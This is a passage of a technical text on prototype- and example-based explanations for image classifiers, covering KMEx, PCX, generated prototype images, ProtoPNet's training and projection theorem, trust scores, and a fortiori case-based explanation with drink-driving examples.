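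In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by giving each class several prototypes. Their method, KMEx, keeps the trained backbone and runs k-means on the feature vectors of each class's training images. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to its closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. These centres become the prototypes. KMEx then replaces the output layer with a rule that predicts the class of the closest prototype by Euclidean distance. Because a centre is an average and not an image, a person sees the training image closest to it.

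Gautam and colleagues applied KMEx to a ResNet34, whose last layer has 512 features. They used 20 prototypes per class for CelebA, where the task is to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, and five per class for the other datasets below. STL-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and QuickDraw contains sketches.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy after KMEx |
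|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| SVHN | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 85.3% |
| STL-10 | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| QuickDraw | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| CelebA | 98.5% | 98.3% |

In a preliminary test on 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per class, accuracy was 78.6% before conversion and 78.4% after. Training the network on CIFAR-10 and converting it took about ten minutes, compared with nearly two hours for ProtoPNet.

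Gautam and colleagues don't report how often the two classifiers agree, which anyone using the prototypes to explain the original network needs to know. As with EBE-DNN, similar accuracy sets only loose limits on how often they disagree. On CIFAR-10, they could disagree on 0.3% to 29.1% of images, and for the bird species the upper limit is 43%. The real figures are probably much closer to the lower limits, since both classifiers use the same features and are likely to misclassify the same images.

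The example with two groups shows how KMEx can disagree with the original output layer. Suppose that layer separates A from B with a horizontal line at height 1.5. With prototypes at (−4,0), (4,0) and (2,3), KMEx assigns all three groups to the same classes as the output layer. At (0,1), however, the output layer predicts A, while KMEx predicts B, because B's prototype is 2.8 away and both of A's are 4.1 away. Few training examples fall in this region, so the disagreement would hardly affect accuracy on ordinary images.

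Gautam and colleagues compared heat maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They measured how far the maps from KMEx diverged from those of the original network, with 0 meaning identical maps. KMEx's average divergence ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 across the seven datasets. The averages ranged from 0.43 to 4.79 for three kinds of network, including ProtoPNet, that were designed around prototypes or similar concepts and trained separately. KMEx had the lowest average on every dataset, which is unsurprising because only KMEx shares its whole backbone with the original network. Two classifiers can also rely on almost the same pixels and still choose different classes for an image near the decision boundary.

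The researchers say that KMEx produces a new model and is not strictly a post hoc method. As with EBE-DNN, the explanation is built in only if one uses the new model in place of the original.

The prototypes depend on the clustering as well as on the network. When Gautam and colleagues used bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a group in two, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 51.1% with the same features. The number of prototypes matters too. Images in CelebA have yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes of the face and the photograph. As the researchers added prototypes, more of these attributes appeared among the images that represented them, so a small set had left out some of the variation within the two classes, and nobody can tell what is missing from the prototypes alone.

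KMEx needs only a backbone and some labelled images, so in principle it would also work with a large vision model trained for other purposes and left unchanged. The prototypes would then be the whole classifier on top of the features, with no original output layer whose predictions could differ from theirs. But the features would have to preserve the differences between the new classes. Hui and colleagues describe a network trained only to tell animals from objects, with five CIFAR-10 classes on each side. If its features collapsed completely, all animals would share one feature vector and all objects another, so no classifier using those features could place more than 20% of the images in the correct one of the ten original classes. In their experiments with similar two-way tasks, they then trained the whole network on the finer classes, and the versions that had collapsed more before this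 second stage ended up less accurate.

### Comparing what contributed to a prediction

Closeness to a prototype shows that an input is typical of some group within a class, but not which features determined the prediction. Two inputs can be equally far from a class mean when one differs from it in a feature that strongly affects the score and the other in a feature to which the output layer gives almost no weight.

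Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compare the contributions of features to a prediction instead of the features themselves. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanation (PCX), treats each neuron in a chosen layer as a concept. They estimate each neuron's contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predicted class's score among the neurons, layer by layer, back towards the input. This gives each prediction a list of contributions, one for each concept.

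For each class, they collect these lists from the training images and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data. The centres are the prototypes, and each is a typical pattern of contributions, so they lie in a different space from the class means and the KMEx prototypes. To show a prototype to a person, they again use the closest training image.

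For a new input, the method calculates how likely its list of contributions is under the mixture for the predicted class. It then subtracts the closest prototype's contributions from the input's. In one example, the network classifies a photograph as a flamingo, and the closest prototype represents flamingos standing in water. Feathers contribute only 0.3 percentage points more than in the prototype, water contributes 2.0 points more, and red colour contributes 3.0 points less. The prediction is a little less typical than most for the class, and a person can see that this flamingo is paler than usual and has more water around it.

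This explanation is more specific than "this looks like a flamingo". However, people name the concepts by looking at the images and regions for which a neuron matters most. A neuron labelled "water" may also respond to other smooth blue surfaces. Dreyer and colleagues say researchers have yet to settle how to choose concepts that people can interpret easily.

They tested whether the prototypes identify concepts that matter to the network by switching off the most important concepts of the closest class prototype one by one. On three networks trained on ImageNet, this lowered the class score somewhat more than it did with prototypes built from average activations (scores of 12.2, 14.2 and 7.4 against 11.1, 13.1 and 5.9). The difference is small, but the test is better evidence than resemblance alone because it changes the network's internal values and measures the effect on its output.

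Contributions were much better than activations at separating similar classes. In one test, Dreyer and colleagues computed prototypes for eight related kinds of animal and used them to classify new images. With contributions, 56–71% of the images were classified correctly, depending on the network, compared with 25–42% for average activations.

The prototypes also revealed problems in ImageNet. The most important concept for the "carton" prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image. One group of carton images that fitted the prototype poorly showed cats sitting in boxes, and the network was using the cats' features as evidence for "carton". In the "tiger cat" class, one prototype represented tigers, probably because someone had confused the names. These prototypes describe what is typical of the training images, including the mistakes, so a close match to one doesn't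 guarantee that the classification is correct or sensible.

Dreyer and colleagues then used the likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They gave three networks trained on the 200 bird species a mix of bird photographs and images from four unrelated collections, including textures and indoor scenes. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance (in per cent) that a method rates a random unrelated image as more unusual than a random bird photograph, so guessing would score 50.

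| Method | What it measures | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PCX, mixture | Likelihood of the contributions for the predicted class | 98.0 |
| PCX, distance | Euclidean distance to the closest prototype of that class | 97.1 |
| Softmax | Highest class probability | 92.0 |
| Energy | All the class scores combined | 87.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the class means in feature space, adjusted for spread | 80.8 |

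The low average for the energy method comes largely from one network. Without it, the average is 95.7, against 98.5 for the PCX mixture. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the energy method did slightly better than PCX, but PCX has the advantage that a person can look at each concept's contribution when PCX makes a mistake. For example, one network classified a blurred scene as a Windsor tie, and PCX rated the prediction as normal. The main contribution came from a concept for blur, which was also important in the class prototype because many training images of ties had low resolution.

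The mixtures become unreliable for classes with few training images, which provide too little data to estimate how the contributions vary together. The user also has to choose the number of prototypes. More prototypes capture finer distinctions but change more when computed from different subsets of the data.

Unlike KMEx, PCX keeps the original output layer, so it explains the original classifier. Its explanations are still post hoc, because the network doesn't use the prototypes to classify. Their faithfulness depends on whether relevance propagation divides the score correctly, and two versions of that procedure produced noticeably different prototypes in the researchers' tests.

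### Images made to represent a class

KMEx and PCX compute prototypes from training images, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, make a prototype image using only the trained network. They begin with random pixels and adjust them until the network gives every class roughly the same probability. Then they change the pixels over 512 steps to raise one class's score. To keep the image from turning into meaningless noise, they penalise large differences between adjacent pixels and randomly rotate, shift and resize the image along the way.

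Unlike a class mean, which shows what the training images of a class have in common, the optimised image shows what the network's score for that class responds to. With an ordinary output layer, that score keeps rising as the feature vector moves further in the direction of the class's weights, well beyond the mean. The highest-scoring image may therefore be unlike any real member of the class.

Tagade and Rumbelow tested whether their images produce activations similar to those from real photographs. For 11 ImageNet classes, they averaged each layer's activations over 100 photographs and compared this average with the activations from the generated image. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the neurons in the same order. In a ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.54 for the generated images, 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class and 0.41 for photographs of other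 classes. The results for a second network were similar.

This is evidence that the images are less unnatural inside the network than earlier optimised images. However, the researchers chose their settings for rotation, shift and size by trying 125 combinations on one class and keeping the one with the highest value of this same correlation, so part of the good result reflects that choice. All the correlations are also fairly close together, so they are a weak test of whether the image shows what matters to the class.

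A more useful test is whether people can predict the network's mistakes from the images. The generated image for "academic gown" included a light-skinned face, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on people with darker skin. They collected about 50 photographs of lighter-skinned people and about 50 of darker-skinned people. The network was right for 72.5% of the first group and 60% of the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few photographs it could easily be due to chance.

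Their second prediction had stronger support. The face was much fainter in the generated image for "mortarboard", the flat cap that graduates wear, so they expected a face to make the network mistake a mortarboard for a gown. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The photographs with faces may have differed in other ways too, such as the size of the cap in the picture. Adding or removing a face in the same photograph would test the prediction more directly.

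Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they have no guarantee against deliberately misleading images. Earlier research showed that someone can alter a network so that the optimised image for a class contains none of the class's usual features, while the network still classifies ordinary photographs as before. A class mean is harder to manipulate this way, since anyone with the training data can recompute it and look at the images near it.

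## ProtoPNet, a network that classifies by comparing image parts

KMEx and PCX start from a network trained without prototypes. Researchers can also design a network around prototypes, so that training adjusts them together with the backbone and the network computes every class score from them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, preprint 2018, published 2019) describes such a network, ProtoPNet, which uses part-prototypes. It compares patches of a new photograph with patches of training photographs and adds up the similarities.

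### An earlier network that drew its prototypes

ProtoPNet builds on a network that Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) described in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* and tested mainly on handwritten digits. Rudin, the critic of post hoc explanations, co-wrote both papers.

In the earlier network, an encoder compresses a 784-pixel image of a digit into 40 numbers. Fifteen learned prototypes lie in the same 40-dimensional feature space. The network computes the squared Euclidean distance from the encoded input to each prototype, then multiplies the distances by learned weights and adds them up to get the class scores. A decoder, trained to reconstruct the original image from the 40 numbers, can also draw any prototype.

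To keep the prototypes close to real inputs, Li and colleagues added two terms to the loss. With m prototypes p_j, n training images x_i and encoder f, these are

R₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min over i of ‖p_j − f(x_i)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min over j of ‖f(x_i) − p_j‖²

R₁ pulls every prototype towards some training image, and R₂ pulls every training image towards some prototype. When the researchers left out R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they left out only R₂, some prototypes were near copies of each other. The prototype network classified digits with 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size.

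A picture of a prototype can mislead. One of the fifteen prototypes looked like a 2, so someone who saw only the picture would take it for evidence about 2s. But its weights were −4.82 for the digit 7, −4.14 for 8 and only −2.69 for 2. The weights are negative because they multiply distances, so an input far from this prototype loses more points as a 7 or an 8 than as a 2.

The network had two limitations that mattered more for photographs. Each prototype stood for a whole image, so the explanation couldn't show which part of the input resembled which part of the prototype. The decoder also lost detail. On small pictures of clothing, the decoded prototypes had fewer stripes and collars than the originals, and the prototypes of computer-generated cars all had the same average colour. Li and colleagues thought the network had learned to discard details that didn't matter for the task, although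 an imperfect decoder could also lose them. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. A blurred picture of a whole bird would explain little, because bird species can differ in a stripe on the wing.

### From a photograph to a class score

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. One of their examples is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. It enters the network at 224 by 224 pixels, and the backbone turns it into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors instead of a single vector. Each vector has 128, 256 or 512 entries, depending on the version of the network. If the photograph is divided evenly, each of the 49 grid cells corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

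Each species has 10 part-prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total, and each prototype has as many entries as one vector in the grid. For every prototype, the network computes the squared Euclidean distance d² to each of the 49 vectors and converts it into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the match is exact. Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, use the same formula in a later network and set ε to 0.0001. With that value, similarity depends on distance as follows:

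| Distance d | Squared distance d² | Similarity s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3.2 | 10 | 0.10 |

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. This reduces 98,000 comparisons to 2,000 numbers, one per prototype, and discards the position of the match. A head prototype contributes the same amount whether the matching patch is at the top or the bottom of the photograph. The score of class k is then a weighted sum:

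score_k = Σ_j w_kj · s_j

where s_j is the highest similarity for prototype j and w_kj is the weight that connects it to class k. There is no bias.

For the woodpecker, the similarity is 6.499 to a prototype showing a red-bellied woodpecker's head and 4.392 to one showing its wing. If both weights are 1, these two prototypes add 10.891 to the score for that species. The network adds the contributions of the remaining prototypes, does the same for the other 199 species, and correctly predicts a red-bellied woodpecker.

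The two similarities look fairly close because the logarithm compresses the differences between short distances. With ε = 0.0001, they correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 for the head and 0.012 for the wing, so the wing patch is about three times as far from its prototype as the head patch is.

The formula also treats distant inputs differently from the nearest-class-mean rule. In the earlier example with prototypes at (0,0) and (4,0), that rule gave the remote point (1,100) a probability of 0.9997 for class A. With ProtoPNet's similarity and a weight of 1 for each prototype's own class, the same point has a similarity of about 0.0001 to both prototypes, so each class gets a probability of almost exactly 0.5. A high score in ProtoPNet requires some patch to be close to a prototype, but out-of-distribution inputs can still score high because the backbone may place patches of an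 unfamiliar object close to a prototype.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes while the output layer stays fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where cross-entropy penalises a low probability for the correct class, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms. These are the cluster cost and the separation cost:

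Clst = (1/n) Σ_i min over prototypes j of image i's class, min over patches z of image i, of ‖z − p_j‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σ_i min over prototypes j of other classes, min over patches z of image i, of ‖z − p_j‖²

Suppose a woodpecker photograph's closest match among the ten woodpecker prototypes is at a squared distance of 0.01, and its closest match among the other 1,990 is at 0.5. The photograph then adds 0.01 to the sum in Clst and −0.5 to the sum in Sep. Training lowers the loss by shrinking the first distance and increasing the second. A patch of plain sky would make a poor woodpecker prototype because it would also be close to patches in photographs of other species.

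Chen and colleagues intended the negative weights to discourage matches with other classes' prototypes as well. Some algebra shows what these weights do. Let S_k be the sum of the ten similarities for class k and T the sum of all 2,000. Then

score_k = S_k − 0.5(T − S_k) = 1.5S_k − 0.5T

The term −0.5T is the same for every class, so it cancels when one class score is subtracted from another. The negative weights therefore never change which class scores highest in this stage. They make the difference between any two class scores 1.5 times as large as it would be with weights of 1 and 0.

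The cluster cost requires only one patch of each image to be close to one prototype of its class. No term in the loss makes the ten prototypes stand for ten different parts of the bird. The training labels give only the species, so people supply words like "head" and "wing" when they look at the results. In examples shown by Chen and colleagues, the three prototypes closest to a photograph of a Florida jay are all wings, and the three closest to a photograph of a cardinal are all heads. Three high similarities in an explanation may therefore be one visual feature counted three times.

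The second stage is projection. Each prototype moves to the closest feature vector from a training photograph of its own class:

p_j ← the patch vector z, among all patches of class k's training images, with the smallest ‖z − p_j‖

Each species has about 30 training photographs with 49 patches in each, so a prototype has roughly 1,470 candidate patches. After projection, every prototype is the feature vector of a real patch. Unlike KMEx, ProtoPNet classifies with the feature vector of the example it shows to people.

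In the third stage, the backbone and the prototypes stay fixed and training refits the weights of the output layer. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ Σ |w_kj|, summed over all pairs in which prototype j does not belong to class k

The penalty applies to 398,000 of the 400,000 weights, those between prototypes and classes other than their own. It penalises absolute size, which pushes many of these weights to about zero. Chen and colleagues wanted this sparsity so that the network would be less likely to reason by elimination, as in "this is a woodpecker because it lacks a sparrow's head". The weights between prototypes and their own classes have no penalty and may move away from 1, so a prototype's contribution to the score is its similarity multiplied by its weight. With everything else fixed, optimising the weights is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better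 than nearby ones but not the best overall.

The three stages can run more than once. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues describe such networks as highly sensitive to the choice of training settings.

### How a prototype becomes a picture

Projection ties each prototype to one cell in the grid of one training photograph. To show the prototype to a person, Chen and colleagues run that photograph through the trained network and take the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the prototype. They enlarge the map smoothly to 224 by 224 values, find the 95th percentile of those values, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above it. The part of the photograph inside the rectangle is the picture of the prototype. The same procedure on a new photograph produces a heat map and a box around the matching patch.

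Under this rule, every box covers at least five per cent of the image, which is about 2,500 pixels or nearly two and a half grid cells. This holds even if the similarity is almost the same across the whole photograph. The box marks where the enlarged map is highest, and that region may be larger or smaller than the area that affected the similarity.

The enlargement also relies on each feature vector describing the pixels in its own cell. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, note that a similarity in the grid may depend on the entire image, because successive layers of a deep network combine information from larger and larger areas. ProtoPNet's code computes the area that can affect each vector but doesn't use it to draw the box. Both they and Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in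 *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found in tests that the pictures misrepresent where the similarity comes from.

### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection changes the prototypes after the backbone has adapted to them, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it doesn't. It concerns an image that the network classified correctly before projection. For each prototype, let d be its distance before projection from the closest patch of that image, and let r be the distance that projection moves it. The theorem assumes that:

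- the patch of the image closest to each prototype stays the same after projection;
- every class has the same number of prototypes, m′;
- each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class;
- for some number δ between 0 and 1, every prototype of the correct class has d ≤ √(1 − δ) and r ≤ (√(1 + δ) − 1)d;
- for the same δ, every prototype of another class has r ≤ θd − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).

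Under these assumptions, projection lowers the correct class's score by at most

Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and raises any other class's score by at most the same amount. The prediction therefore stays the same if the margin was at least 2Δ.

The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) equals 2 + δ(1 − δ), which is greater than 2 for every permitted δ. With ten prototypes per class, the required margin is therefore always above 20 log 2, or about 13.9, and is largest at δ = 0.5.

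| δ | Largest move, correct class | Largest move, other classes (before subtracting √ε) | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% of d | 0.5% of d | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.9% of d | 4.9% of d | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 22.5% of d | 18.4% of d | 16.2 |
| 0.9 | 37.8% of d | 4.7% of d | 14.7 |

Chen and colleagues say the theorem covers images that the network classified correctly "with some confidence". At a margin of 13.9, the softmax probability of the predicted class is about a million times that of the runner-up. The theorem does not guarantee that an image with a smaller margin keeps its predicted class after projection.

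The assumption about weights doesn't match the first training stage, where the weights for other classes are −0.5. Those weights make every difference between scores 1.5 times as large, so the same guarantee holds if the margin is also 1.5 times as large, which means at least 20.8. There is no correction this simple if the stages run again after the output layer has been refitted.

The theorem also requires a much larger margin than necessary when projection moves the prototypes only slightly. In the table, the required margin stays near 14 even when the permitted moves are tiny, although such moves can barely change the scores. The similarity formula gives a tighter limit. If no prototype moves by more than 0.5% of its distance from the image's closest patch, and the first three assumptions hold, then no similarity changes by more than about 0.01. With ten prototypes per class, the margin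 changes by no more than about 0.2. The theorem's high threshold therefore doesn't show that projection usually does harm.

Whether projection does harm depends on how far it moves the prototypes. Peng and colleagues report that projection changes the network abruptly and lowers accuracy, but also that ProtoPNet's prototypes were already very similar to features of training images without it. Both findings can hold because the similarity formula is steepest at short distances, so small moves can matter for the closest matches. With ε = 0.0001, a patch that matches a prototype exactly has a similarity of 9.2, which drops to 6.9 if the prototype moves by only 0.03. Refitting the output layer after projection may recover some of the lost accuracy.

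### Accuracy in the original experiments

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same backbone and were trained on the same photographs, cropped closely around the bird. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
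| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the weaker ordinary networks and at most 3.5 points less accurate than the stronger ones. Its highest accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 82.3% for the best ordinary network. ProtoPNet's results also spanned a narrower range, which suggests that the prototype layer limited how much a better backbone could help, although six backbones are too few to be sure.

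On cropped photographs, adding the scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of one of the best networks of the time. The combined network still computes its scores from similarities to prototypes, but it has three times as many prototypes, so a complete explanation is three times as long. On uncropped photographs, the three ProtoPNets scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, and their combination scored 80.8%. Chen and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet on photographs of 196 models of car, where it was within 3 points of the ordinary networks and a combination of three reached 91.4%.

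These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, reported 84% on the birds with a single ProtoPNet, though with a different training set-up.

### What a built-in explanation secures

Chen and colleagues argue that post hoc methods don't show how a network reaches its decisions, whereas ProtoPNet's explanations consist of similarities that it uses to classify. They make the same point about networks that highlight the important regions of an image. Someone could afterwards find the training patches that most strongly activate one of such a network's units and call them prototypes. But the network wouldn't use those patches in its calculation, so the explanation might not be faithful.

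The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why people regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable. The output layer is linear and easy to analyse, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the linear layer and the exclusive use of prototypes, but it can't guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful, which depends on what people see in the pictures.

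Anyone who has ProtoPNet's 2,000 similarities and the weights can recompute every class score. If the weight of the woodpecker's head prototype is 1 and its similarity falls from 6.499 to 4.499, the species' score falls by exactly 2. This calculation requires no retraining, unlike removing neighbours from the training data, and no rule for dividing a score among neurons, unlike PCX. Unlike KMEx, ProtoPNet also has no separate original network that might disagree with the explanation.

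The network's predictions don't depend on the prototypes' pictures. If someone randomly shuffled the pictures among all 2,000 prototypes without changing the feature vectors, every similarity score and prediction would stay the same, but the explanations would be nonsense. So the network's use of the scores isn't evidence that the pictures show what the scores measure.

For the pictures to do that, the boxes must contain the pixels that produced the similarity, and a person must notice the resemblance that the network measured. The similarity of 6.499 between two woodpecker heads could come from the red crown, the shape of the bill or the blurred leaves behind the bird. It may also reflect something that people overlook. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that ordinary JPEG compression can sharply reduce the similarity between patches that look alike to a person.

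Even with perfect pictures, a person who sees only the most similar prototypes may not have enough information to tell which class wins. Soria and colleagues illustrate this with an invented network that has five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
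| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 as an emperor penguin and 115 as a royal penguin, so the network classifies it as a royal. The second scores 137 and 115, so the network classifies it as an emperor. In both images the most similar prototype is the royal beak, with a similarity of 8. An explanation that showed only this prototype would be the same for both images and would indicate the wrong species for the second. Such an explanation has imperfect consistency, as Dasgupta and colleagues use the term, even though every number in it is correct.

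Soria and colleagues then trained ProtoPNets on real datasets and asked how many prototypes a person would need to see before the predicted class was certain. They listed the prototypes from most to least similar and assumed that each one left off the list could have any similarity from zero up to the lowest on the list. On the 200 bird species, a person would need to see 239 prototypes on average, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones. The average on the cars was 12 for correct predictions and 141 for wrong ones, and on handwritten digits it was about 9.

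They conclude that nearly all explanations with only the ten most similar prototypes are misleading. The averages don't establish this, because they don't show what share of individual explanations fail. The test is also strict, because it lets the unlisted similarities take any combination of values in the permitted range, including combinations that no photograph would produce. Ten prototypes might therefore identify the right class for every real photograph and still fail the test. For the birds, though, the gap between 10 and 239 is large enough that people shouldn't assume the displayed prototypes determine the decision without checking the rest of the sum.

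## Drink-driving cases and the reading of points near a decision boundary

The prototypes most similar to an input can fail to show which class it belongs to, as with the two penguin images. The class depends on which side of the decision boundary the input falls, so some researchers choose examples by their position relative to the boundary as well as their closeness to the input. Such examples are easy to misread, because an input's distance from the boundary is a poor guide to its distance from the training data.

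### Distance from the boundary and distance from the data

In the earlier two-class example, the prototype of class A is at (0,0), that of class B is at (4,0), and the decision boundary is the line x = 2. A point (x, y) on A's side has the margin

(x − 4)² + y² − (x² + y²) = 8(2 − x)

which is eight times its distance from the boundary. The second coordinate cancels out, which is why (1,0) and (1,100) had the same probability.

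The point (1.9, 0) has squared distances of 3.61 to A and 4.41 to B, and the softmax gives A a probability of 0.69. The point lies almost halfway between the prototypes, so the modest probability reflects a resemblance to both. The point (2, 9) has a squared distance of 85 to each prototype and gets a probability of 0.5, but it is more than 9 away from both and resembles neither. The point (−10, 0) has squared distances of 100 and 196. Its margin is 96 and its probability of A is almost exactly 1, even though the nearest prototype, A, is 10 away.

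Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that compares distances to the training data instead of class scores:

trust score = distance to the closest other class / distance to the predicted class

The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example, after removing a chosen share of the class's examples from sparsely populated regions. This keeps an outlier or a mislabelled example from determining the score. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used the remaining examples would make the same prediction if the score is above 1 and a different one if it is below 1.

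The table treats the two prototypes as the entire training data, so there is nothing to remove.

| Point | Distance to nearest prototype | Distance to boundary | Probability of A | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0.9997 | 3 |
| (1.9,0) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.11 |
| (2,9) | 9.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (−10,0) | 10 | 12 | almost exactly 1 | 1.4 |

Far from the data, the trust score and the margin move in opposite directions, because the trust score is a ratio and the margin is a difference. As a point moves left from (0,0), its margin grows without limit while its trust score falls towards 1. The point (−10,0) has a higher probability of A than (1,0), but its trust score is less than half as large.

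However, a low trust score doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar or ambiguous. The point (1.67, 0), which lies between the prototypes, also scores 1.4. Telling the two cases apart also requires the distance to the nearest example, which is 1.67 for this point and 10 for the earlier one. DkNN's credibility has the same weakness.

Jiang and colleagues found that high trust scores identified correct predictions with higher precision than the classifier's own confidence did, and that low trust scores did the same for incorrect predictions. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about the data, a classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier where the trust score is high and probably disagrees where it is low.

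### What mixed neighbours can mean

An input near the boundary often has neighbours from both classes. Suppose six of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are labelled "cat" and four are labelled "dog". The photograph may be ambiguous, so that people would hesitate over it too. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the four neighbours labelled "dog" may show cats. Or the features may be poor. In that case, the input clearly shows a cat and the four neighbours show dogs, but the backbone puts them close together because all five animals are lying on grass.

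A person can often tell these situations apart by looking at photographs, but it is harder with a table of measurements. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004), in *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation*, suggest that people can learn from similar cases with different outcomes, because the features that don't match must account for the difference unless the data is noisy. The difference could also come from something nobody recorded. Two drinkers with the same weight, sex, meal, drinking time and number of drinks may still get different breathalyser results.

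One response is to clean the data with a method like Wilson's editing algorithm. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, warn that this may also delete cases that are "correct but idiosyncratic".

Neighbours that all belong to one class are easy to misread as well. *Interpretable Deep Learning Classifier by Detection of Prototypical Parts on Kidney Stones* (2022) applied ProtoPNet to images of kidney stones and plotted each image's prototype activations as a point on a two-dimensional map. A new image landed among points of its own class, which the paper interprets as a sign of high certainty. But training pulls images of the same class together, so this mostly confirms that the network's prediction is firm. The map also may not show how far away the neighbours are, because it was drawn with UMAP, which places points mainly according to which other points are their neighbours and adjusts for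 how spread out those neighbours are. An input like (−10,0) could therefore appear in the middle of class A.

### Why a borderline case can convince more than a close one

Most displays of examples start with the training example closest to the input. In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argued that an example between the input and the decision boundary often supports a prediction more convincingly. They developed the idea for two medical decision-support tasks. Cummins and Bridge illustrate the idea with a friend in a bar who thinks you are too drunk to drive. She would be more convincing if she mentioned someone who was over the limit after drinking less than you have, rather than someone just like you who was over the limit.

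Suppose a classifier predicts that an 80 kg man who drank 3 units of alcohol in two hours after a full meal is under the limit. Three earlier drinkers who match him in weight, sex, meal and time drank 1, 2.8 and 4.5 units, and all three were under the limit. The nearest neighbour is the man who drank 2.8 units, but the one who drank 4.5 gives the strongest support. More alcohol can only raise the level in the blood, so if 4.5 units left one man under the limit, 3 units should leave a similar man under it too. The nearest neighbour doesn't establish this, since 2.9 units might be enough to put a man over. The man who drank 1 unit is almost no help. If the prediction were "over", the order would reverse, and the best example would be someone similar who drank less than 3 units and was still over.

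This is an a fortiori argument, the term Doyle (2005) uses in the thesis *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*. The thesis's system supported decisions about bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children, and doctors at a hospital in California used and evaluated it for a season.

The argument supports a claim about the drinker more than a claim about the classifier. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge this, saying that they aim for justification, which means convincing the user that the answer is correct, rather than transparency, which means explaining how the system found it. Their classifier takes a weighted vote of the three nearest neighbours, and the man who drank 4.5 units may not be one of them. The three voters are a built-in explanation of the decision, while the borderline case is a post hoc one. The classifier might not even follow the rule that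 more alcohol means a higher level. If the three drinkers closest to the man with 3 units were over the limit, it would predict "over" for him while still predicting "under" for a similar man with 4.5.

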